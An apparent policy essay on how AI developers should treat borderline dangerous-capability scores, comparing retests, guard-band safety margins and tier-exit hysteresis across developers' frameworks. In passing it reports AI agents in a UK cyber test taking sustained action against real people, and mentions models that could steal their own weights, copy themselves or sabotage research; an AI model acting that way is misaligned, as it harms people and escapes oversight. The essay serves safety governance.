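No comparable standard exists for AI. Government institutes have begun to repeat developers' work, but so far their repeats are weak precedents for retesting borderline scores. The joint exercise studied methods rather than particular models, and it kept the models anonymous. CAISI compared DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models with American ones but did not place them in a risk tier.

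Both Chinese models were also open-weight, so CAISI could download them and run them on its own servers. With a closed model, an outside body depends on the developer's cooperation. Ross Kelly (2026) relays reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK institute would not get access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A framework that relies on outside confirmation needs a rule for cases where no outsider can test the model.

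Besides limited access, pauses in an evaluator's work can make it hard to test again. During a cyber test at the UK institute, AI agents took sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October. A developer with a borderline cyber score in September would have had trouble getting a second test there.

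### What developers promise about retests

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards could be released only after a follow-up assessment confirmed that it didn't need stronger ones. Under changes from April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Such a review can catch bad reasoning, but it doesn't repeat the tests.

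OpenAI's written policy, by contrast, favors the lower tier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes a plan to run less intensive "Scalable Evaluations" routinely and rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. The Safety Advisory Group may stop testing if the Scalable Evaluations look safe, but a high score may need confirmation. OpenAI can offset this bias by setting the first cutoffs low, or by protecting the model during the deeper study, as it did with Astra.

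### The model's tier during the retest

The serious objection to testing again is that staff may be using the model to write code or run experiments during the retest. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that developing and testing more capable models internally carries risks of its own. A model that can attack computer systems or help steal its own weights could do harm before any public release.

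The delay is longest for borderline models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer tests of a model near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings raise questions. By then the developer may have trained the model further, so the second test measures a different system. Pilditch adds that slow testing leaves less time to fix any problems it finds.

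This objection rules out retesting under the lower tier's safeguards, but it is much weaker if the model has the higher tier's safeguards until the result is in. The Forum reports that some developers already install safeguards that would be adequate for any plausible outcome and finish the tests during a limited release. The possibly unneeded safeguards then last a few weeks, whereas rounding up and never retesting would keep them in place indefinitely.

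The interim tier also affects how fast the developer works. If the model has the lower tier's safeguards during the retest, the developer has no reason to hurry, because every week of delay is another week of cheaper operation. If it has the higher tier's safeguards, the developer wants a quick result, but it also wants that result to be the lower tier, so it should fix the stopping rule and the maximum number of tasks before the retest begins. Some retests will reach that maximum without the model's score crossing either boundary, and the plan has to specify a tier for those models too. Leaving them in the higher tier prevents a developer from avoiding the safeguards by running a test too short to settle anything.

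## The case for a safety margin below the cutoff

Even after a retest, a developer has to decide how far below the cutoff a score must be before the model gets the lower tier's safeguards. A developer with a safety margin decides this before testing by setting a lower line, such as 40% for a cutoff of 50%, and applies the higher tier's safeguards as soon as a model scores above it.

There are two reasons to act before a score reaches the cutoff. The measured score may be lower than the true score, and the model may improve before the next test. Developers tend to speak of a single "buffer" for both, but the two require margins of different sizes.

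### Error today and progress before the next test

The margin for measurement error depends on the standard error, so a developer can shrink it by using more tasks. The margin for progress depends on how many points a model could gain before its next test, which falls with more frequent testing but not with more tasks.

In an invented example, a developer's scores rise by 2 percentage points a month and it tests every three months. With 400 unrelated tasks and a cutoff of 50%, a score of 46% or less gives 95% confidence that the model is below the cutoff today. The model could gain another 6 points before the next test, so the developer should act once the score reaches about 40%. With only 40 tasks, it should act at about 29%. If it keeps the 400 tasks but tests every month, it can wait until about 44%.

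The two margins also require different responses. A model that scores 48% on the 400-task test may already be over the cutoff, so it needs the higher tier's safeguards now. A model that scores 42% is almost certainly below the cutoff today, so the developer can keep using it under the lower tier while it builds the next safeguards and schedules the next test sooner. If those safeguards take two months to build, the margin should be 4 points wider, because the model might cross the cutoff just after a test.

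### Guard bands

People who check products against legal or technical limits have worked with margins for decades. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, covers cases such as measuring mercury in a water sample. It calls the gap between the limit and the highest acceptable measurement a guard band. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, describes a guard band as "a safety factor built into the measurement decision process".

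To set a guard band, the inspector doubles the standard error to get what metrologists call the expanded uncertainty, U. The inspector then subtracts a multiple of U, most commonly one, from the limit and accepts only items that measure below this acceptance line. With a multiple of one, an item measured exactly at the line has a 2.3% chance of being over the limit if the errors follow a bell curve, and items with lower measurements have a smaller chance.

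The table applies some of ILAC's guard bands to an AI test with a cutoff of 50% and unrelated tasks.

| Guard band | Largest chance that an accepted item is over the limit | Margin with 40 tasks | Margin with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0.83 U | 5% | 13 points | 4.2 points |
| U | 2.5% | 16 points | 5.0 points |
| 1.5 U | 0.16% | 24 points | 7.5 points |

Metrologists call a strict cutoff, one with no guard band, "simple acceptance" or "shared risk". OIML explains that the producer and the user of a measurement agree, at least implicitly, to share the consequences of wrong decisions. This describes AI poorly, because most of the people whom an under-protected model could harm have not agreed to share those consequences.

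A guard band can favor either side, and for a given test it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. OIML gives the example of a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard error of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only if the radar reads 107 km/h or more. A developer that demands clear proof before moving a model to a higher tier gives the model the same benefit of the doubt that these police give the driver.

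Regulators sometimes limit the measurement uncertainty instead of requiring a safety margin. For some measuring instruments, the expanded uncertainty (U) can be at most a third of the permitted error, and the inspector then applies the limit with no margin. An AI regulator could allow a cutoff with no margin on any test with a U of 5 points or less. A test would need about 400 unrelated tasks to be that precise. Models very close to the cutoff would still get the wrong tier almost half the time, but few models with true scores more than 5 points away would. Anti-doping authorities use a fixed margin based on the largest uncertainty they accept from any laboratory. A fixed margin would treat all AI developers alike, but it wouldn't reward those that built more precise tests.

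ILAC also distinguishes the risk for a single item from the average risk over many. An inspector might wrongly accept only 2% of items on average and still have nearly a 50% chance of being wrong about an accepted item close to the limit. The average is low when few items are close to the limit. AI developers can't count on few of their models scoring close to a cutoff while those models keep improving.

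### The price of a small test

A developer can rule out a true success rate of 50% with 95% confidence if a model with exactly that rate would score as low as the tested model, or lower, at most 5% of the time. On 40 tasks, such a model solves 14 or fewer 4.0% of the time and 15 or fewer 7.7% of the time, so the tested model can solve no more than 14, or 35%. On 400 tasks, the limit is 183, or about 46%.

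| Number of tasks | Most the model may solve | Margin below 50% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 40% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 25 points | 13% |
| 40 | 14 | 15 points | 32% |
| 100 | 41 | 9 points | 62% |
| 400 | 183 | 4 points | 99% |
| 1,000 | 473 | 3 points | Over 99.9% |

A smaller test needs a larger margin. A developer that saves money by writing only 40 tasks will put most models with a true rate of 40% in the higher tier, although they belong in the lower one. To place such a model in the lower tier 95% of the time, it needs roughly 270 tasks. The margin therefore gives the developer a reason to improve its test, which a strict cutoff doesn't.

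A developer would get the same lines by rounding up borderline scores when missing safeguards are 20 times as harmful as needless ones. In practice, the difference is that a developer can publish a margin as a number before the test. When Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4's result in the bioweapons trial "sufficiently close" to the limit, outsiders couldn't tell how close a result had to be to count.

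The developer must use the right standard error to calculate the margin. If it wrote the 400 tasks in groups of five, with a ρ of 0.5 within each group, the highest acceptable score is about 171 tasks solved. If it ran 40 tasks ten times each, the highest acceptable score is about 42% under Miller's assumption about how difficulty varies. A developer that mistook those runs for 400 separate tasks would accept scores up to 46%.

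A guard band can take up most of the permitted range if the measurement is poor. OIML gives the example of a property with an upper and a lower limit, measured with a standard error of a quarter of the distance between them. Only measurements in the middle tenth of the range then give 95% confidence that the item is within its limits.

Anthropic's bioweapons trial, with its uplift limit of 2.8, had a similar problem. If the trial's ± figures are 95% intervals, the group with Opus 4 would have had to average about 38% or less, an uplift of 1.5, for the trial to rule out an uplift above the limit. The group actually averaged 63%. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the guard band would have covered almost three quarters of the range between no help and the limit. Anthropic would have needed a larger trial to clear any moderately helpful model.

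### Approval rules in factories

In *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions*, Jiang and Yang (2026) recommend a margin for the factory approvals described earlier, where a process passes if its Cpk index is at least 1.33. Under their rule, the inspector calculates a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the index and approves the process only if the interval's lower end is at least 1.33.

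Jiang and Yang examined 18 dimensions of manufactured parts in detail, with 32 measurements of each. Eleven had an index of at least 1.33 by the usual calculation, but only three would pass the stricter rule. Jiang and Yang had deliberately included many dimensions near the cutoff, so the drop would be smaller in an ordinary sample. Still, 151 of the 500 dimensions in the full dataset had an index within 0.10 of the cutoff. For the dimensions they examined that were just over the cutoff, the lower end of the interval was about 0.2 below the estimate, so the stricter rule would reject nearly all of those 151.

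One of the three that passed shows the risk of relying on a margin. Its index was 1.89 and the lower end of the interval was 1.60, well above the cutoff. Both figures depended on the assumption that the measurements followed a bell curve. When Jiang and Yang used a distribution that fitted the data better, the index fell to 1.24, which is below the cutoff even without a margin.

A guard band based on the standard error covers only chance error. OIML assumes that inspectors have already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. AI developers rarely know how much their tests understate a model's abilities, so they need a separate allowance for this, which they can't calculate from the score.

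Jiang and Yang's main finding is about how the index relates to actual defects. For one dimension almost exactly at the cutoff, the estimated defect rate was 33 parts per million. If the process varied 13% more than estimated from the sample, a typical error with 32 measurements, the rate would be 211 per million. A small error in the index can therefore hide a large error in the defect rate. The same may be true of AI test scores. An attack usually fails if any step fails, so a modest gain in skill at every step can greatly increase the chance of completing it. No one has measured how test scores relate to harm well enough to convert one into the other, so a margin that looks generous in points could be too small.

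### The margins that developers and regulators have published

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a numerical margin. It measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

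A model just under the trigger at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. Growth between tests could therefore use up most of the buffer, leaving only that factor of 1.5 to cover errors in the tests.

The buffer was also hard to check because the policy didn't convert it into test scores. One of the policy's tests, on whether a model could operate and copy itself without help, had a cutoff of 50% of tasks. On such a test, a sixfold buffer in effective compute would equal about 26 points if scores rose by 10 points with each doubling, and about 8 points if they rose by 3. An outsider would need to know the rate to tell whether Anthropic had put the trigger in the right place.

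Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It instead required an argument that each model was sufficiently far below the thresholds, along with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect the results. The company kept the fourfold testing interval but extended the period of post-training improvements that the margin had to cover from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

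Anthropic's current policy has no numerical buffer. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also writes that adding earlier thresholds for automated AI research, with less demanding safeguards, "may be sensible".

Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds mainly to allow for model progress between full assessments. An alert should warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. If models improve faster than expected, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds to preserve its "safety buffer". Its framework doesn't state the size of that buffer.

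The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the broadest list of reasons for a margin. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign the code must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. The code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size.

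| Margin | What it covers | Number | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Progress between tests, plus some error | Sixfold effective compute | Activate the next safeguards, or pause training and investigate |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Distance from the threshold, estimated informally | None | Argue that the model is far enough below |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Progress between full assessments | None | Assess how close the model is and make a response plan |
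| European Commission | Progress, testing errors and failing safeguards | None | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included |

Two other parts of the EU code could help developers decide how large a margin to use. Under one, they are to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If a developer's models had typically scored 8 points higher in later tests than in tests before release, it could add 8 points to the margin for chance error. Under the other, developers are to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, which requires a forecast of progress. The code also requires developers to give details of their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office. They may send it through a secure channel, so the public may never see the figures.

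Anthropic's reason for dropping its number is a fair objection to any precise buffer for progress, but a much weaker one to a margin for chance error, which a developer can calculate from the number of tasks and how they are grouped. A developer could publish the margin for chance error as a firm number and the buffer for progress as a provisional one, to revise as it learns how fast its models' scores rise.

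### Borderline cases at the second line

Critics can object that a margin only moves the problem. The line at 14 of 40 tasks is also a cutoff, and a model with a true rate of 35% will score above it about 43% of the time. A team whose model solves 15 tasks will be tempted to argue that one task shouldn't matter.

Scores near the new line will be just as noisy, as the objection says, but mistakes there have different consequences. On a 40-task test, a model with a true rate of 50% gets the lower tier's safeguards about 44% of the time under the strict cutoff and 4% of the time with the margin. Most of the models whose tier now depends on chance have true rates well below 50%, so the usual mistake is applying safeguards the model doesn't need. The margin only works if the developer enforces the second line as strictly as the first. If it makes an exception for a model that solved 15 tasks,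 the next team will ask for one at 16.

A developer can also use more than two outcomes. ILAC describes a scheme in which an item passes if its result is below the limit by more than the guard band and fails if it is above the limit by more than that. Results in between are a "conditional pass" if they are below the limit and a "conditional fail" if they are above it. With 40 tasks, a cutoff of 50% and a guard band of U, a model passes if it solves up to 13 tasks and fails if it solves 27 or more. A model that solves 18 gets a conditional pass.

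These labels are useful only if each leads to a definite action. The international standard *Statistical methods*, which covers the same kind of decision, states that it gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result, so an AI developer has to write its own. For example, it could apply the higher tier's safeguards to every model with a conditional result and retest the model on tasks reserved for that purpose. It would also need to decide what score lets a model return to the lower tier, which may require a separate cutoff.

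### Alerts that come too often

A margin for progress is meant to trigger a warning while the model is still safe. If no danger follows several warnings, staff may stop taking them seriously. Small tests make this worse. A model with a true rate of 30% would trigger the warning 19% of the time on a test of 40 tasks, but almost never on a test of 400.

Developers can also respond to a score that reaches an alert threshold by raising the threshold. Google DeepMind's response plan can include a new alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This will sometimes be correct, because the first threshold may have been much too low. But the company decides this after seeing the score, with the same incentives that make discretion risky at the cutoff itself.

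Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a similar correction but made it harder. If the next tier's safeguards weren't ready, the company had to pause training while it investigated. If it found that the test had triggered too early, it could resume training only after building new tests and updating the policy with its board's approval. A developer that doesn't want to pause training could at least publish the old threshold, the new one and its reasons for the change.

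A margin can also be so wide that every new model falls within it. Suppose scores rise by 5 points a month instead of 2, and the developer still gives its models 40 tasks every three months. It would then have to act on any score above 20%. If its current models already score 25%, every new model will exceed that threshold, so exceeding it will no longer distinguish one new model from another. Using 400 tasks and testing monthly would raise the threshold to about 41%. If progress is so fast that every new model exceeds the threshold even with monthly testing, the developer should build the next tier's safeguards immediately instead of waiting for a test result.

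### Warning levels between biological thresholds

A numerical margin requires a score, but the most serious biological thresholds describe a whole project, from designing a weapon to using it, and developers can test only parts of it. They need evidence about nearly every step to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but they can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one step that the model can't do or that no one has tested. Even an honest developer will therefore tend to find that the model is below the threshold.

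In 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for non-novel biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It introduced protective measures for both anyway. The extra protection may have been wise, but no rule fixed in advance required it, and another developer with the same evidence could have chosen not to add it.

A 2026 proposal would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add intermediate warning levels between them. Each level would concern a step that currently stops people from making a weapon, with separate levels for knowledge and practical execution. Each trigger would be something developers can measure, such as how long trial participants take to finish a step with the model's help or how often a human has to correct the model's work. Developers would commit to the triggers and matching safeguards beforehand, and after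 a trigger they would have to justify not adding protection.

The proposal would let partial evidence count toward caution and give outsiders something more specific to check than a judgement about the whole project. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are a step in this direction. They cover significant risks below its critical levels and call for proportionate safeguards, but they are still broad descriptions of what a model can do, whereas the proposal asks for measurements of single steps. The proposal doesn't define its levels, which would take specialists who know which steps hold attackers back.

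More triggers also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a developer used ten independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of going off by mistake, 40% of safe models would set off at least one. Requiring two triggers before acting would lower this to 9%, but it would also delay the response to a model that had removed only one bottleneck. If that was the last bottleneck between an attacker and a weapon, a single trigger should be enough. The developer would therefore have to rank the steps by importance when it sets the levels, before it knows which ones its next model will pass.

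## The case for making tiers harder to leave than to enter

A safety margin applies to each model regardless of how its predecessors scored. But developers release models in series, and a series whose scores stay close to a cutoff can change tier with almost every release. A developer can prevent this by moving a model family into the higher tier at the cutoff and moving it out only when a later model scores below a second, lower line.

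Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat set to 20°C might turn the heating on at 19° and off at 21°, because with a single threshold at 20°, small draughts would keep switching the boiler on and off. The Schmitt trigger, an electronic circuit from the 1930s, does the same with a noisy voltage. Its output switches on when the voltage rises past an upper level, switches off when the voltage falls past a lower one, and stays unchanged between the two.

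### A series of releases at the cutoff

Suppose a test has a cutoff of 50% and a standard error of 3 points, which takes about 280 unrelated tasks. A developer releases a series of models, each with a true score of exactly 50%. If the same cutoff applies to entering and leaving a tier, each model is equally likely to land on either side of it, so two consecutive releases land in different tiers half the time.

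Now the developer adds an exit line at 44%. A family in the higher tier leaves it only if chance pushes a score down by more than 6 points (two standard errors). This happens in 2.3% of releases, so the family stays there for 44 releases on average.

The difference matters because a single under-protected release can do lasting harm. Over five releases, the chance that at least one gets the lower tier is 97% with a single line, compared with 11% with a separate exit line if the model family starts in the higher tier.

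The table shows the results for other true scores, assuming every release in the series has the same true score. If a single cutoff is used for both entering and leaving the higher tier, the chance of entering is also the share of releases placed in that tier.

| True score of every release | Chance of entering the higher tier, per release | Chance of leaving it, per release | Long-run share in the higher tier with two lines |
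|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 84% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.3% | 96% |
| 47% | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 44% | 2.3% | 50% | 4% |
| 41% | 0.1% | 84% | 0.2% |

Families at or above the cutoff get much steadier protection, and families well below it are hardly affected. Most of the needless safeguards fall on families a few points under the cutoff. A plain safety margin with its line at 44% would lead to more needless safeguards, because it would put a model with a true score of 44% in the higher tier half the time.

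The exit line doesn't help with the first model in a series. If its true score is 50%, it has an even chance of starting in the lower tier. The next release or two will probably correct the label, but by then the first model is already in use. A developer worried about that also needs a margin at the entry line.

These figures also assume new questions for each release, but developers often reuse a test. If the draw of questions accounts for a third of the variance and affects two releases equally, their tiers differ 39% of the time instead of 50%. The labels change less often, but an unusually hard set of questions lowers every score in the series, and an exit line can't correct that.

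### Why a drop in the score is weak evidence

New models are usually at least as capable as the ones they replace, so a small drop in score is more likely to be noise than a real decline. An old score should therefore still count after a developer has a new one.

Suppose the cutoff is 50%, the last model scored 51%, and the new one scores 49%, each with a standard error of 3 points. Based on its own score alone, the new model has about a 37% chance of a true score at or above the cutoff. If the developer has good reason to expect a gain of 2 points between releases, the old result predicts 53% for the new model, and averaging this with the measured 49% gives 51%. The chance that the new model's true score is at or above the cutoff then rises to 68%, even though its measured score is below the cutoff.

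This argument fails if the new model isn't really a successor to the old one. In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, about two weeks after it had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. Haiku was the smaller and cheaper model, so there was no reason to expect it to match Sonnet, and its lower tier didn't mean that a model line had moved down. A rule that carried the tier over to a company's next release would have required ASL-3 safeguards for Haiku because of Sonnet's abilities.

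A developer can also weaken a model on purpose. OpenAI lists two ways to do this, filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making a trained model unlearn it. It counts both as safeguards, and its 2025 framework abandoned what it called the "flawed approach" of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model. This is the right precedent for an exit rule. If refusals or unlearning could lower a model's tier, the developer could remove the other safeguards, and an attacker who undid the training would face no others.

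### Endangered species and share indexes

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has for decades used a one-way delay in its Red List, which sorts species by extinction risk, partly with numerical cutoffs. A species counts as Endangered, for example, if it has fewer than 250 mature individuals. The IUCN moves a species to a higher threat category "without delay", but to a lower one only if "none of the criteria of the higher category has been met" for at least five years.

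Without the wait, a species near the cutoff of 250 could change category with each survey, and might lose attention after one good breeding season. But the wait can also leave a truly recovered species with an outdated label for years, competing for conservation money with species in more trouble.

A pure waiting rule would be an inefficient way for AI developers to guard against chance error. A family whose true score is exactly at the cutoff will score below the cutoff twice in a row 25% of the time. Getting close to the 2.3% that a 6-point gap achieves would take five or six low scores in a row. Waiting works better against real fluctuations, such as a good year for a bird population. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that scores poorly until outsiders learn how to use it well, where waiting a few months would help.

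Share indexes use a gap between the entry and exit thresholds instead of a waiting period. The FTSE 100 consists of roughly the hundred most valuable companies on the London Stock Exchange. At each quarterly review, a company outside the index joins if it has risen to 90th place or higher, and a member leaves if it has fallen to 111th or lower. The gap spares funds that track the index from trading shares whenever two companies swap places near 100th. As a result, a company in 105th place can be a member while one in 95th is not.

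Like a thermostat, the FTSE rule puts its entry and exit lines on either side of its cutoff, rank 100, so it makes entry harder as well as exit. Copying this for risk tiers would be a mistake. With an entry line at 53% and an exit line at 47%, a model family with a true score of 50% would have only a 16% chance of entering at each release, and could go unprotected for a long time. A tier for dangerous models should have its entry line at or below the cutoff, with the exit line below that.

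### How developers can lower a tier now

OpenAI's framework has no separate rule for lowering a model's tier, so its ordinary procedure would apply, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leadership decides. Leadership can also act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", and the board can reverse leadership's decision. Moving a model down therefore requires no more evidence or approvals than moving it up.

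Anthropic's policy, which was still current in December 2026, has no such rule either. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report. Every report has to discuss which thresholds the company's models have crossed, and the two officials could drop such a finding in any report. Anthropic must do extra analysis for a significantly more capable model, but not for a model that it finds less dangerous than it had thought.

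Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. This sets a minimum level of protection for models over the threshold, but it leaves open when a model stops counting as over it, which an exit rule would settle.

Google DeepMind can raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, which changes the threshold for every later model. An exit rule would instead keep the threshold fixed and require better evidence about the one model.

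OpenAI's one explicit provision for reducing safeguards depends on competitors' releases instead of evaluation scores. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company. A developer could likewise announce ordinary tier changes publicly.

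### What a successor inherits

Both companies have rules that let one model's result carry over to another, but only some of them work in the cautious direction.

| Rule | What carries over to the next model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Ordinarily no extra safeguards, if it derives from a model below High and there is no reason to suspect a significant gain |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
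| Anthropic, 2025, since replaced | The last full assessment, unless the new model is notably more capable |
| Anthropic, 2025, since replaced | A pause in training until ASL-3 security is ready, if the model is at least as capable as one that needs it |
| Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4.5 | A report on the risk of sabotage, if the model clearly exceeds Opus 4.5 |

OpenAI's 2025 rule does roughly the opposite of hysteresis, because it specifies how a model inherits the lower tier but not how it inherits the higher one. It also compares each model with the one it came from, so if a developer repeatedly fine-tunes a model, each step could look insignificant even though the total gain is large. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment.

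The 2025 rule on pausing training comes closest to hysteresis. Anthropic measured "at least as capable" by effective compute, so a low score by chance on a weapons test would not have exempted the new model from the requirement. But the rule applied only while the security standard was unfinished. The same policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training of a model approaching a threshold from just below, but it had no similar provision for a model that had crossed a threshold and later scored just under it.

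Anthropic's sabotage reports show how a duty carried over from an earlier model can spare a developer from having to settle a borderline case before acting. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage report for the model anyway, because it had promised one for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. However, the promise would not cover a successor that was only about as capable as Opus 4.5.

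OpenAI's August rule uses an existing model, Sol, as the cutoff, but a new model can still be borderline. Someone has to decide whether a slightly lower score means that the new model is less capable than Sol.

### Leaving a tier by rewriting it

Setting the exit threshold below the entry threshold only helps if the thresholds stay fixed. Developers have removed some tiers and triggers, which does not require any model to score lower.

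GPT-4o's medium rating for persuasion ended in April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no operational part in its work. These changes removed little protection, since a medium rating had not blocked a release.

Anthropic changed a more important trigger in October 2024. Its first policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and operate without help. Anthropic made this trigger a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. It explained that such abilities would not by themselves call for ASL-3. No model moved down, because all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, since it chose the original trigger while still working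 out what the threats were.

Developers need to be able to correct bad thresholds, but changing a threshold could then become the easiest way to move a model out of a tier. To prevent this, a developer could require any existing model that a new threshold would place in a lower tier to pass the exit test before removing any of its safeguards.

### Equal scores in different tiers

The obvious complaint about hysteresis is that it is unfair. Suppose two companies each have a model that scores 47%. One company's previous model scored 51%, so its new model stays in the higher tier. The other company has never tested a model before, so its model goes into the lower tier. The two models may be equally dangerous, but only the first has the stronger safeguards.

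Part of the difference is justified, because the first company's history is evidence about its new model unless the company trained that model in a very different way. From the public's point of view, the complaint is a reason to require stronger safeguards on the newcomer's model rather than weaker ones on the first company's.

A regulator could remove newcomers' advantage by treating any first model that scores between the two lines as if it had come from the higher tier. But this would place more newcomers in the higher tier by mistake. A first model with a true score of 47% would get that tier's safeguards 84% of the time, instead of 16%. The same mistake costs a newcomer more than an incumbent, which has usually built those safeguards already.

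Companies could also try to avoid an earlier model's tier by giving the next model a new name and calling it a new family. A rule based on lineage or general capability is harder to avoid than one based on product names.

False alarms are a more serious problem. With the entry line at 50% and the exit line at 44%, a family with a steady true score of 47% has a 16% chance of entering the higher tier at each release. Once there, it stays for about six releases on average. If its true score is 44%, a false entry is rarer and lasts about two releases.

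In practice, rising abilities weaken this objection. If each release improves by one point, a model family that enters the higher tier by mistake at 47% will belong there three releases later, and the false alarm will only have brought the safeguards in early. The objection is stronger where progress has stalled or where the rating was provisional from the start. A model that entered because its developer couldn't rule out the higher tier may not have scored above any cutoff, in which case it isn't clear what score would let it leave.

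The IUCN can correct a species' category at once, without the five-year wait, if it finds that the original category was a mistake. An AI developer could make the same exception after finding a grading fault, such as a test that counted refusals as correct answers. The exception has to exclude chance error, though. If a lower score on a rerun were enough to show that the first rating was a mistake, the exit line would have no effect.

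### Exit tests and review dates

A developer can limit most of these drawbacks by writing down in advance what a model must do to leave a tier. The exit test should use new tasks and a version of the model without refusals, and testers should put at least as much effort into drawing out its abilities as they did when the model family entered the tier.

The developer should also define the gap in standard errors rather than points. With about 1,100 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, so an exit line at 47% gives the same 2.3% chance of a wrong exit as the 44% line did with 280 tasks. A model family a few points below the cutoff could then leave the tier much sooner, which would give the developer a reason to pay for a better test.

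Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing by luck. If a company runs a new exit test every month on a model exactly at the cutoff, it has a 24% chance of passing at least once in a year. The company could reduce this chance by allowing one attempt per release, or by combining the results of all attempts on the same model.

Exit tests are of little use if nobody runs them, and a developer that finds the safeguards cheap may never bother. Setting a review date would help, because the developer would have to retest the model and publish the result by then, and the model would stay in the higher tier unless it passed. This is safer than the expiry date some people would use, after which the higher rating lapses, because that would reward a company for waiting. Anthropic's 2025 policy had something close to a review date, since the company had to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least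 once a year. But that review covered whether the safeguards still worked, not whether the models still needed them.

Lowering a tier could also require more people to agree than raising one. Anthropic already requires extra approval in a related case. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a risk report themselves, but they need the explicit approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. An argument for removing a model's safeguards deserves at least as much scrutiny, because the people making it usually have a product that would be cheaper to run without those safeguards.

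## The case for letting judgement decide

With strict cutoffs, safety margins and exit lines, a developer decides beforehand on a rule that turns a score into a tier. A developer can instead ask a group of people to weigh the score with everything else they know about the model, without being bound by any single number. Most large developers allow this to some extent. Anthropic has relied on it heavily in deciding whether its models can automate AI research, because by early 2026 it could no longer answer that question with automated tests.

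### Evidence that a single score leaves out

A test covers only the part of a capability threshold that someone has turned into tasks. A model can cross a cutoff without showing the ability the cutoff stands for, as Astra did on a biology test where OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. It can also stay under a cutoff because nobody wrote a task for the step that matters. People who know how the test works can notice both mistakes, which a rule based only on the score would repeat for every model.

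In October 2024, Anthropic gave similar reasons for replacing predefined tests with an argument about each model. It wrote that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

A panel can also reach a firm conclusion from several results that are each too weak to settle the question alone. Suppose five tests each put a model one standard error below the cutoff. A model exactly at the cutoff would score that low on any one test 16% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent and equally large, the average of the five is 2.2 of its own standard errors below the cutoff, and a model at the cutoff would average that low only 1.3% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the tests share a weakness, such as poor prompting. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a model at the cutoff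 would average that low about 10% of the time.

But a developer could do this averaging with a formula and publish the weights in advance. Judgement is more useful for evidence that has no obvious numerical score, such as what OpenAI's experts saw when Astra broke into a hardened browser, or an engineer's reasons for not trusting a model with a week of work.

### A threshold without a test

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows why a company might want this freedom. It has redefined the threshold repeatedly since introducing it.

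| Policy | What a model has to do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower level: fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper level: dramatically accelerate progress |
| February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
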